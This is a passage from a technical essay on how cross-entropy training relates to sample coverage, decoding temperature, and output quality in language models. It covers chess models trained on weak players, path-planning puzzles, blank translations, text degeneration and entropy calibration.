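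Good coverage is also necessary, in that a model without it will fail on some task. One such task counts an answer as correct only if the model is at least 2N times less likely to give it than the expert is. In N draws, the model finds a correct answer at most half as often as the expert does in one. This is a worst case, and a model with poor coverage may do well on tasks that don't depend on the answers it rarely gives.

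Best-of-N also needs a reliable score to pick out a high-quality answer, because coverage only makes it likely that one is among the samples. A proof checker can provide that score for a proof, but there is no equivalent for a short story. Reinforcement learning also depends on good answers appearing among a model's own samples, but *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) leaves open whether coverage lasts through such training. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), coverage tended to shrink in the largest models tested and grow in the smallest.

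### From loss to a number of samples

A low enough loss does guarantee coverage. With natural logarithms, the paper's bound is

Cov_N ≤ KL(P‖Q) / (log N − 1).

Apart from a constant factor, it follows that a shortfall of at most ε requires a sample budget of about

N ≈ exp(KL/ε).

If the divergence is measured in bits, the budget is 2^(KL/ε). The divergence is computed over a whole response, so it usually grows with the response's length, and doubling the divergence squares the budget.

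The leaky model shows how pessimistic this formula can be. Its divergence over 200 tokens is 2.9 bits, so for a shortfall of 10% the formula gives 2²⁹ samples, or more than 500 million. But the model produces each real text only 7.5 times less often than it should, because 13% of its output is clean and otherwise perfect. Thirty-two samples would have a 99% chance of including at least one clean text.

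A few responses that the model misses entirely can also make the bound uninformative. Suppose one response in a thousand is of an unusual kind, and none of the 100 training examples include it. The model with the highest likelihood gives that kind zero probability, so the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Yet the model misses only a thousandth of the data, and its coverage is excellent.

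The paper's main theorem says that likelihood training improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy. For the model that makes n training examples most probable, and leaving out constants, the bound has the form

Cov_N ≲ A / (n log N) + B / n.

A and B measure how rich the family of possible models is. A counts fine differences between models, while B counts only very large differences in the probabilities they give to a text. Neither term explicitly contains the length of the text, and both tend to shrink as N grows. The divergence, however, can grow with length, and it does so proportionally in one simple family that the paper constructs.

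The proof relies on the heavy penalty for missing a real text. A model that makes a training example 1,000 times too rare falls about 10 bits behind the true distribution on that example. If it does so on 500 examples out of 10,000, it is about 5,000 bits behind. It could make that up only by giving the other examples more probability than the true distribution does, and with enough data it can gain little this way. A model that gives much of the data far too little probability therefore can't have the highest likelihood. This is a point in favour of cross-entropy, because the same feature that makes it penalize junk only lightly also keeps the model able to produce rare texts.

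Chen, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length on small transformers. The models had to find a path through a graph in which every step led to a new layer of nodes, and some nodes were dead ends. In 5% of the problems, a rule too hard for the models to learn determined which valid path appeared in the data. As the number of intermediate layers rose from 8 to 16 and 24, the final divergence grew in proportion. Coverage stayed about the same, because the hard problems were still only 5% of the data, even though each one added more loss.

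The theorem requires that some model in the family match the data exactly, which no network does for human writing, and that training find the model with the highest likelihood. For a simplified type of language model, the paper shows that plain gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting parameters, can still produce coverage that gets worse with length, but rescaling the steps fixes this.

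The guarantee also depends on good answers already occurring in the data reasonably often. If 10% of the data's answers are correct, the guarantee carries over to correct answers, but any loss can be ten times as large, so losing 1% of the data's responses could mean a 10% shortfall on the task. If a kind of brilliant answer appears once in a billion responses, even a perfect predictor would need about a billion samples to produce one. The theory supports the claim that prediction preserves the best of what people have written, but it doesn't cover whether a model can write something better.

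### When a lower loss means worse coverage

The theorem compares finished models. During training, coverage can still get worse while the loss improves. Chen, Huang and colleagues produced this effect with another graph task. Each graph had four valid paths, only one of which appeared in the data. In 90% of graphs, the choice of path followed one rule about odd and even numbers, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but extracting it was too hard for the model.

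The researchers first trained a model on an equal mixture of these two kinds of graph and a third kind, then fine-tuned it on the 90:10 mixture, using fresh examples throughout. The divergence kept falling, but coverage improved at first and then worsened, as the model became better at the common rule by becoming worse at the rarer one. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best for Best-of-N with many samples.

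We can see why in a simplified version where a model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart. The model could choose each rule half the time, for a loss of 1 bit, or the common rule 90% of the time, for a loss of 0.47 bits. The table gives the chance of finding the right path.

| Model | Loss | One sample | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1 bit | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90:10 split | 0.47 bits | 82% | 96% |

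The model with the lower loss is much better when a user takes the first answer and somewhat worse when a checker can pick from eight. The 90:10 split accurately reflects the uncertainty, but a search for the right answer works better if it tries the unlikely option more than 10% of the time. The paper suggests choosing between checkpoints by a tournament instead, which counts the held-out examples to which each model assigns a much lower probability than a rival does. In the experiment, this picked better checkpoints for Best-of-N than choosing the lowest divergence did.

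*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a real language model. The researchers used cross-entropy to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 12,000 competition mathematics problems. The model had to answer without written reasoning. They then measured pass@N, the chance that at least one of N answers is correct, on 500 other problems.

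| Passes through the training data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With more training, the model's first answer was right more often, but it found far fewer solutions when given many attempts. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. On the test problems, the model gave more and more probability to the answer it rated most likely, which was often wrong, so further samples mostly repeated it.

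They illustrate this with two problems. One model gives a probability of 1 to the right answer on the first problem and to a wrong answer on the second, so it scores 50% however many samples it draws. Another model gives each right answer a probability of 0.1. It scores only 10% with one sample, but 65% with ten and over 99% with fifty.

This example counts against the training procedure more than against cross-entropy as a standard. On these two problems, the certain model has an infinite loss because it gave one right answer a probability of zero, while the hesitant model has a loss of 3.3 bits. Cross-entropy on unseen problems would therefore favour the model that does better when many answers are sampled. This kind of overconfidence develops when a model is trained repeatedly on the same answers, whereas developers typically pretrain on each text about once. But the graph experiment used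 fresh examples throughout, so repetition can't explain every loss of coverage.

As a remedy, Chen, Raventós and colleagues replaced the loss on each training answer, −log q, with

−log (1 − (1 − q)^N),

where q is the probability the model gives to the answer. This is minus the log of the chance that N samples include it. Once q is well above 1/N, raising it further gains almost nothing, so training moves on to answers the model is less sure of. With N = 1 the formula is ordinary cross-entropy.

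The new loss improved results with many samples but made single answers worse. The original problem was much milder when the training data included worked solutions. After five epochs, cross-entropy scored 60.9% on pass@64 and 9.9% on pass@1, while an approximate version of the new loss scored 64.3% and 7.8%.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces the overconfidence to choices that the training text doesn't explain. In one test, small models learned to find a route through a branching graph. When the examples ran from start to finish, the first step was a choice between two branches, and nothing in the text explained which was right. Pass@k for large k rose and then fell during training, and the models became very confident in wrong branches as well as right ones. When the examples ran backwards from the destination, there was no choice to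 make, and pass@k quickly became and stayed nearly perfect.

School mathematics problems gave a similar result. Half the training solutions were in prose and half in Python code. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the model learned to commit to one kind per problem, and its success over many attempts eventually dropped sharply. The drop was small when each problem came with both kinds, even though the overall mixture was the same. Forcing the model to vary the first tokens of its answers also recovered part of the lost success without retraining, so fine-tuning had made the alternative solutions rare but hadn't erased them.

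## Experiments with chess and artificial tasks

It is hard to tell whether a language model writes better than the people it learned from, because nobody can measure numerically how well those people write. Chess players do have ratings, so researchers can train a model only on games by weak players and then test whether it plays better than they do.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

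In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on games from the online server Lichess. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters each, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. (An average player is rated around 1500.) The games were plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and the networks learned to predict the next character by minimising cross-entropy. The training data contained only the moves and the result of each game, with no board, rules or player ratings.

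Each model then played 300 games against weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish, whose ratings on Lichess were roughly 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. The researchers tried temperatures from 1.5 down to 0.001. At 0.001, a model almost always plays its most likely move.

| Rating cap in training | Rating at temperature 0.001 | Above the cap? |
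|---|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450–1500 | yes |
| 1300 | about 1500 | yes |
| 1500 | about the level of its players | no |

The first two models beat their caps only at low temperatures. *Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), a shorter account of the same work, traces the idea to a similar result from Maia 1, an earlier network that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but plays at about 1500.

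To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took positions from 100 games played by the model with the 1000 cap. They then used Stockfish to evaluate the moves the model would make in those positions at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top five | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
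| 0.001 | 29.6% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

The gain averaged about two percentage points but was very uneven. In most positions the temperature made little difference, while in some the low setting raised the chance of winning by more than five points. This fits the way weak players often play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of the data, in which a player picked at random supplies the move in each position. As in the author example, the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy averages over the people behind the data, here k players:

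f(move | position) = (1/k) × [f₁(move | position) + … + fₖ(move | position)].

If the model samples from these probabilities directly, its expected score is the mean of the players' expected scores, so it can't beat the best player. The next theorem is that sampling at every low enough temperature beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most likely move does.

Suppose a position offers seven plausible moves. Each player finds the best one 40% of the time and spreads errors evenly over the six others, at 10% each. A model that samples at a temperature of 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. A model that always plays the likeliest move finds it 100% of the time. In between, a temperature of τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5 the best move gets

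0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 73%,

and at τ = 0.25 it gets about 98%.

This also works with a single player who has random lapses, since that player would produce the same data. Most of the players don't have to know the answer either. If one player in ten is certain of the best move and the other nine pick among the seven moves at random, the best move has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/7, or about 23%, against 13% for each of the others, so it still wins the vote.

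Lowering the temperature fails when many players make the same mistake. Suppose half the players fall for a trap, 40% find the best move, and the other 10% play various other moves. A model that imitates them will still play the best move 40% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, it will fall for the trap almost every time, because that is the most common move.

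The researchers suspect that something like this held back the model with the 1500 cap. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may be much like a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. To support this, they measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety at each higher cap. They could do this only for positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. All three models ended up near 1500, and the experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that this is about as well as a network of this size can play without being given the board position.

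When the same team lowered the temperature of several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, the models scored better on reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. This is reasonable evidence that low temperatures remove errors when a question has one right answer, though it doesn't show that the models became better than the people who wrote their training data. Stories are a harder case because they have no single right next sentence. If most writers would use the same cliché, a low temperature will favor it.

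Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves did find such solutions, but their training rewarded winning.

### Pooling what different people know

The theorem about direct sampling assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in every position. Authors are not like that, since lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose each gets 90% of questions right in their own field and 10% in the other's, so that on an even mixture each scores 50%. If each also writes 90% of the texts in their own field, a model sampling at a temperature of 1 scores

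0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

A model that only matches its data can therefore be better overall than any author of that data, although on a particular question it is no better than the author who knows most about it.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this and two other ways a model could outperform its sources. They built a large web of facts about invented people and places, so that no model could have already learned them, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it. In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had its own mistaken beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, a small, old language model, was trained on these paragraphs and answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts, as in the chess theorem.

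Another experiment used specialists who each knew as little as 1% of the facts. With enough specialists, the model came close to perfect accuracy if they mostly wrote about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as they wrote more outside their fields.

No single expert could answer the hardest questions, which combined facts known to different experts, such as who wrote a book and where its author was born. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the model's accuracy to 37%. When it wrote down the intermediate step first, it answered more than 60% correctly.

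Prediction seems to pool existing knowledge very well but combine it much less reliably, at least in models this small. That matters for original work, which often combines what different people already know. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover discovering skills that none of the sources had.

### A plan that training fails to find

These results depend on training producing a good predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple puzzle where training fails to do this. Several separate paths lead outwards from a central point. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the start and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from start to goal.

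The only difficult step is the first, where the model must choose an arm. After that, it can find the link that leads outwards from the last point it wrote and copy the next point. An easy way to choose the arm is to trace the links from the goal back to the centre, but the model would have to do this internally before writing anything.

In ordinary training, the model predicts each token after seeing the true tokens before it, a practice called teacher forcing. It therefore sees the correct first step when it predicts the second, and so on along the path. It soon learns the lookup trick, which the researchers call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. After that, the model can learn to plan only from predicting the first step, which is difficult. Tracing an arm back takes several operations in a row, and the answer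 is usually wrong unless all of them are right. If there were four operations with ten candidates for each, the model would have to search 10,000 combinations, and the loss would barely change as it got closer to the right one.

The researchers trained several models on 200,000 of these puzzles until they fitted the training answers perfectly, then tested them on new puzzles of the same size. The results for GPT-2 Large were as follows.

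| Arms | Points on each path | Ordinary training | Answer written backwards | All steps predicted at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |

After ordinary training, the model did no better than choosing an arm at random. When started on a random arm, it followed that arm to the end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Mamba, a network with a different architecture, failed in the same way.

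Writing the answer backwards removes the difficult choice, as it did in the route-finding test by Nguyen and colleagues. Teacherless training, the method in the last column, replaces the true earlier tokens with meaningless placeholders, so the model has nothing to copy from and must work out the whole path from the prompt. This method succeeded on some puzzles and failed completely on others, and two smaller models learned almost nothing with it.

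The model goes wrong at the first step, so the failure is not a slow build-up of small errors. Nor is it a fault in what cross-entropy rewards, since a model that guesses among five arms has a loss of 2.3 bits at that step, compared with zero for one that plans correctly. Training doesn't reach this lowest-loss solution. A defence of cross-entropy that describes only the perfect predictor therefore leaves out whether training can produce it.

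How far this extends to real writing is uncertain. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a story in which Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to have been a double agent on Alex's side. The author has to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. A model reading from left to right could learn to explain the betrayal after the fact without learning to plan the revelation beforehand. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained only on raw stories would introduce arbitrary conflicts and then resolve them with contrived endings.

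This is a plausible account of a fault that readers notice in machine-written fiction, but the researchers didn't test it. They say they haven't shown the failure in very large models, and that it's unclear whether it affects ordinary text generation. Real training data also contains synopses and reviews that reveal the ending first, which might help the way backwards answers do. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a reply to the paper, notes that teacherless training did not work consistently, and describes the extension to more complex planning as a conjecture.

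### Tasks with many right answers

Unlike the star puzzle, which has one solution, a request for a joke has many possible answers. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents four tasks in which a model has to keep producing new valid answers.

- In sibling discovery, the model learns a hidden network of parents and children from examples, and must name two children followed by the parent they share. The researchers compare this to the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where the last word connects the other two.
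- In triangle discovery, it must name three points in a hidden network that are all linked to one another.
- In circle construction, it must write a jumbled list of links that can be rearranged into a closed loop.
- Line construction is the same, except that the links form a line.

Their measure, algorithmic creativity, is the share of a model's outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. In one of their illustrations, a model produces eight answers. Three break the rules, two copy training examples and one repeats an earlier answer, so the score is 2/8, or 25%. The measure captures originality and variety well, but it doesn't account for how good each valid answer is.

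The researchers argue that next-token training makes these tasks needlessly hard. The standard version of sibling discovery has 5 parents with 500 children each. A model that picks the parent first needs to know only which children belong to each parent, 2,500 facts in all. But the parent comes last in the text, where the model can infer it from the two children. According to the researchers, the model then never learns to choose the parent in advance and has to learn which children go together, and there are about 1.25 million such ordered pairs.

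Adding teacherless training to ordinary training raised the creativity score of Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on all four tasks, and by nearly five times on the two discovery tasks. The score rose mainly because the model copied its training examples much less. A small diffusion model, which starts with every token masked and fills in the text over several rounds, scored up to five times as high as an ordinary transformer of similar size. Teacherless training, however, did little for small transformers.

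Putting the parent first helped ordinary training on the sibling task, as the explanation predicts, but it still scored well below teacherless training. In the other three tasks, no order is better than any other. Nagarajan and colleagues present this as a challenge to remedies that have the model predict part of the future or rearrange the text, such as those in *The Factorization Curse* (2024) and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025).

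These results are weaker evidence against next-token training than the star puzzle is. The models did learn the tasks, but with much less originality from the same data, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as the data grows. Pretraining data is vast, so the gap may be small for common kinds of text. Rare kinds of connection, however, will have few examples even in a very large dataset. On real news summaries, teacherless training made larger GPT-2 models only slightly more varied at a given quality, and on one of the two datasets the difference wasn't always noticeable.

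### Choosing at random before writing

Temperature adds randomness as the model picks each token. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried adding randomness to the input. They put a meaningless random string, or seed, in front of every training example, then prompted the trained model with new seeds. Even with greedy decoding, which normally gives the same answer every time, the model produced many different valid answers. Without seeds, Gemma showed almost no creativity on these tasks at any temperature they tried.

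A seed may help because it lets the model settle on one idea before it starts, instead of keeping many ideas open at every token. The researchers say they don't really understand why it works. In an independent attempt to reproduce their experiments with a smaller model, seeds beat temperature on the discovery tasks only when the software restricted sampling to the 50 most likely tokens, a common default that itself limits variety. Seeds did not help the diffusion model.

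The method requires special training, which takes a lot of resources, and later researchers have looked for versions that need fewer. One prompt in *String Seed of Thought* (2025) gives the model a random string with each request, to use as the basis for its random choices. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) has a similar prompt in which the model makes up the string itself. *Moir* (2026) reports that when the 7-billion-parameter chat model OLMo 2 generated text without a prompt, more than 52% of its outputs began with the same formatting marker, an effect of post-training. With one random token in front, the most common opening appeared only 0.66% of the time. This is much more varied, but variety in the first token does not guarantee better text.

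*ConlangCrafter* (2025) provides better evidence. It describes a system that uses language models to invent languages. The system picks basic features at random, such as the order of subject, verb and object, and then has a model write the description at a temperature of 0.6. The resulting languages scored 0.60 for diversity and 0.43 for internal consistency. Getting close to that diversity by raising the temperature alone required a temperature of about 1.4, and consistency fell to 0.34. Making random choices in advance therefore reduced consistency less than making them word by word. But the designers already knew which features of a language could vary, and listing the ways a novel's plot could vary would be much harder.

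## Experiments that compare a text's probability with its quality

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers tested translation systems and early language models and found that the texts these models assigned the highest probability were often among the worst, which should not happen if a lower loss always meant better writing. Researchers have since used stronger models to study narrower questions about correct answers and about how models behave over long texts.

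### The blank translation

A neural translation system predicts a translation one token at a time, given the original sentence. In 2019, most systems used beam search, which extends only a few of the most likely partial translations at each step and so can miss the most likely translation overall. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly, so that the program always finds the most likely translation. Each added token lowers a text's probability, so their program could abandon a partial translation once it was less likely than the best complete translation found so far.

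They tried this by translating 2,169 English news sentences into German. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Missed the likeliest translation | Blank translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the translation model assigned the highest probability to an empty translation. Beam search produced good translations of these sentences only because it failed to find the empty one. A stronger system still assigned the highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of sentences.

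A blank translation can be more probable than a full one partly because its probability depends on a single token, the marker that ends the text, while a full translation's probability is the product of many. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) gives an example from a German-to-English system in which a 20-word translation has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 and the blank about 1 in 7,600. But developers often used label smoothing, a change to the cross-entropy loss that reserves a little probability for wrong tokens. With smoothing, the blank becomes the more probable of the two, because the full translation drops to about 1 in 27,000 and the blank to only 1 in 12,000.

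Shi and colleagues had removed every blank translation from their training data, so a perfect predictor would have given blanks zero probability. They traced the error to the end marker, which closes every training sentence, so the network learns to give it a fairly high probability anywhere, even at the start. When they used a different end marker for each sentence length, blanks fell from 52.5% of outputs to 2.5%. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) reports that blanks were also the most probable output much less often under a loss that lets a model give some tokens a probability of exactly zero.

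A perfect predictor can still have a bad mode if its data contains any noise. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper for which people could write 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. Suppose that one time in a trillion, the data contains one of ten bad outputs instead, such as a blank. Each good abstract then has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰ and each bad output about 1 in 10¹³, so the most probable output is a bad one. Sampling from the same model would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion tries.

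Other noise has the opposite effect. If each word in a 100-word story has a 10% chance of being misspelled, a sampled story has ten mistakes on average, and about one in 38,000 has none. But the most likely story has no mistakes, for the same reason that a low temperature removed blunders from the chess models' play.

Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the modes of LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023. The mode was blank for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and most of the other prompts were factual questions with a single answer. Two versions fine-tuned on full replies had blank modes for 16% and 7.7% of the prompts.

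Much of the conflict between probability and quality disappears when the texts compared have the same length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, a translation system's likeliest output was blank, but its likeliest output of 12 tokens was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Yoshida and colleagues found that the likeliest output of a given length was nearly always fluent if that length was long enough. When Stahlberg and Byrne limited exact search to the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search on the same sentences. A blank translation is the likeliest mainly because it is short, so it is poor evidence that a model assigns higher probability to bad writing. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) still finds that probability falls with length on every task it tests.

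### Loops and gibberish

In open-ended writing, the most likely text is often repetitive. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens each. They measured the perplexity of each continuation under the same model and counted how many ended in a loop, repeating a phrase at least three times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
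|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.5 | 28.94% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.7 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.1 | 0.36% |

One beam-search continuation of a story about unicorns in the Andes repeated the name of a Mexican university until it ran out of space. Such loops continue because the model gives a phrase more probability each time it recurs. The model found human writing much less predictable than the most probable text. Human writing seldom stayed predictable for long, and often moved from easy words to surprising ones.

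Plain sampling, by contrast, produced texts that were less probable than human ones and often incoherent. One mentioned a made-up animal called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together receive too much probability. This is a real example of the small leak in the earlier calculation.

Their remedy was top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling. An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens. If that number is 40, top-k excludes good words when hundreds would fit and admits bad ones when only two or three make sense. The nucleus, the set of tokens that top-p keeps, grows when many words are plausible and shrinks when few are. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, that discarding tokens below a suitable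 probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could occur in real text.

Holtzman and colleagues went further and argued that larger models trained on the same loss were unlikely to solve the problem. People avoid stating the obvious, they wrote, whereas models trained word by word must favour "the lowest common denominator". This is a good objection to always choosing the likeliest word, but not to cross-entropy, which is lowest when informative words keep their true probabilities. (Other researchers did change the loss to discourage repetition, in a method called unlikelihood training.)

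### Ratings across the range of probability

These experiments compared the most probable texts with samples. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied texts with probabilities between those two in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They gave a version of GPT-2 the first 20 words of a text and had it write 30 more tokens. Crowdworkers then rated 100 continuations, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities, on a scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

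Quality ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the likelihood trap. For example, among the continuations of one prompt about a phone menu, the text at −229 was nonsense, the text at −86 was reasonable, and the text at −23 repeated the prompt.

Fewer than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples were probable enough to fall into the trap. In the range where almost all of them lay, more probable text was better on average. This helps explain why moderately low temperatures and top-p sampling were so useful with these models.

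Probability alone did not determine the ratings. When the researchers paired texts of equal probability, raters preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those from plain sampling. The researchers also built a sampler that favoured texts with a high overall probability but rejected any above a cutoff. It did worse than all the token-by-token methods. One reason may be that a single cutoff doesn't suit every prompt, since some prompts allow far more predictable continuations than others.

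The ratings are a rough measure of quality, because raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, and 30 tokens are too few to show whether a writer has anything interesting to say. The curve separates sensible text from nonsense and repetition, but it doesn't show where an excellent paragraph would fall.

### Typical surprise

Information theory offers an explanation for the middle of the curve. A text's surprise is its total loss, and a typical text's surprise is close to the entropy, which is the average surprise.

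Take the earlier coin that lands heads 60% of the time. For 100 tosses, the entropy is 97.1 bits. A sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a surprise of

60 × 0.737 + 40 × 1.322 = 97.1 bits,

while 100 heads in a row has a surprise of only 73.7 bits. The usual variation around the average is about 3 bits, so the likeliest sequence is more than eight times that far below it. It is the least surprising sequence if someone knows the coin's probabilities, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin.

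Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that people find a text natural when its surprise is close to the entropy. They tested this with more than 3,000 rated summaries and stories. The best-rated texts clustered around the model's entropy, and the worst-rated ones were mostly too predictable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher ratings.

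The hypothesis explains why predictable text can be dull, but text with typical surprise isn't necessarily good. Most texts sampled from a model have roughly typical surprise for that model, even if the model is bad, and a mediocre human story can be exactly as surprising as a great one.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a decoding method. At each step, the method computes the average surprise of the next token, then keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to that average until their probabilities add up to a chosen share. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.4 and twelve others have 0.05 each. The average surprise is 3.1 bits. The most likely word has a surprise of 1.3 bits and each of the others has 4.3, so the others are closer to the average. With a share of 50%, the method keeps ten of the rarer words and drops the most likely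 one. Nucleus sampling with the same share would keep the most likely word and two of the others.

When people rated stories generated by a fine-tuned GPT-2, the method's best setting averaged 4.15, compared with 4.09 to 4.13 for the other methods and 4.12 for human-written stories. The margin of error was about 0.02, so the new method did little better than the others. GPT-2 probably did not write stories as well as people did. The raters judged short texts for qualities such as fluency, and they probably could not detect the differences that matter in a story.

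### Likely answers and correct answers

Quality is easier to measure for questions with right answers. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared probability with correctness for eight decoding methods on six sets of tasks, including mathematics, medicine and programming. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Across different questions, more probable answers were usually more often correct, especially in mathematics. But changing the decoding method or its settings to produce more probable answers did not reliably raise accuracy. Among repeated answers to the same question, the more probable ones were not consistently better.

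Differences in question difficulty could explain these results. A model's answers to easy questions are probable and correct, while its answers to hard questions are less probable and often wrong, so probability tracks correctness across the whole set. This doesn't mean that a more probable answer to a hard question is right. The main exception was a test of following instructions, where base models' more probable answers were more often wrong.

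*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar limit. As the minimum probability for accepting an answer was raised, the accuracy of the paper's quality check rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper therefore recommends using probability to filter out bad answers rather than maximising it.

### Errors that build up with length

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, ask whether a model's uncertainty about its own writing matches its loss on human writing. A model Q is entropy calibrated if

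H(Q) = H(P, Q),

where H(Q) is its average surprise at its own texts and H(P, Q) is its cross-entropy on human ones. Recall the three words that could follow "The cat slept on the". A model that gave "mat" a probability of 0.98 would have an entropy of 0.16 bits but a loss of 3.3 bits, so it would be far too confident. A model that spread its probability evenly would have an entropy and a loss of 1.58 bits each. It would be calibrated even though its probabilities were wrong, so calibration is a weaker condition than accuracy.

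The researchers tested base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, amateur stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over the course of human text, but the entropy per token kept rising over the course of the models' own text. Earlier studies had found more mistakes as entropy rose. As in the recurrent networks of 2015, each odd token becomes part of the context and makes another one more likely.

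To estimate how much scale should help, Cao and colleagues use a simple model in which a text derails whenever the writer produces a token it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the word at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α, and training used m tokens, the chance of derailing at each step is roughly proportional to

m^(1/α − 1).

For the programming data, α was about 1.5, so a thousand times more data would cut the chance to a tenth. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, and at 1.1 the same increase would only cut the chance roughly in half. Ordinary text has so many rare words that a larger dataset always contains new ones that appear just once.

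The real models behaved much as this predicts. A model ten times larger had only about 11% less calibration error on the two kinds of prose, but half as much on code. The newer model families improved faster than the older ones, perhaps because of better training data. The link to word frequencies is tentative because it rests on only three datasets, but the slow improvement on prose was measured directly.

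Models can still write long, coherent texts because developers correct for excess entropy after pretraining. Lowering the temperature reduced the entropy, and so did instruction tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with good responses. Both also raised the loss on human text, which means the models gave less probability to some of what people write. The largest tuned models became too confident.

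### Calibration without losing variety

This cost isn't inevitable in theory. Applying a temperature to whole texts, instead of separately to each token, can calibrate a model without raising its loss, but nobody can compute it because it requires a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues prove that a faster procedure exists. It adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to the future entropy, meaning how uncertain the model would be about the rest of the text if it chose that token:

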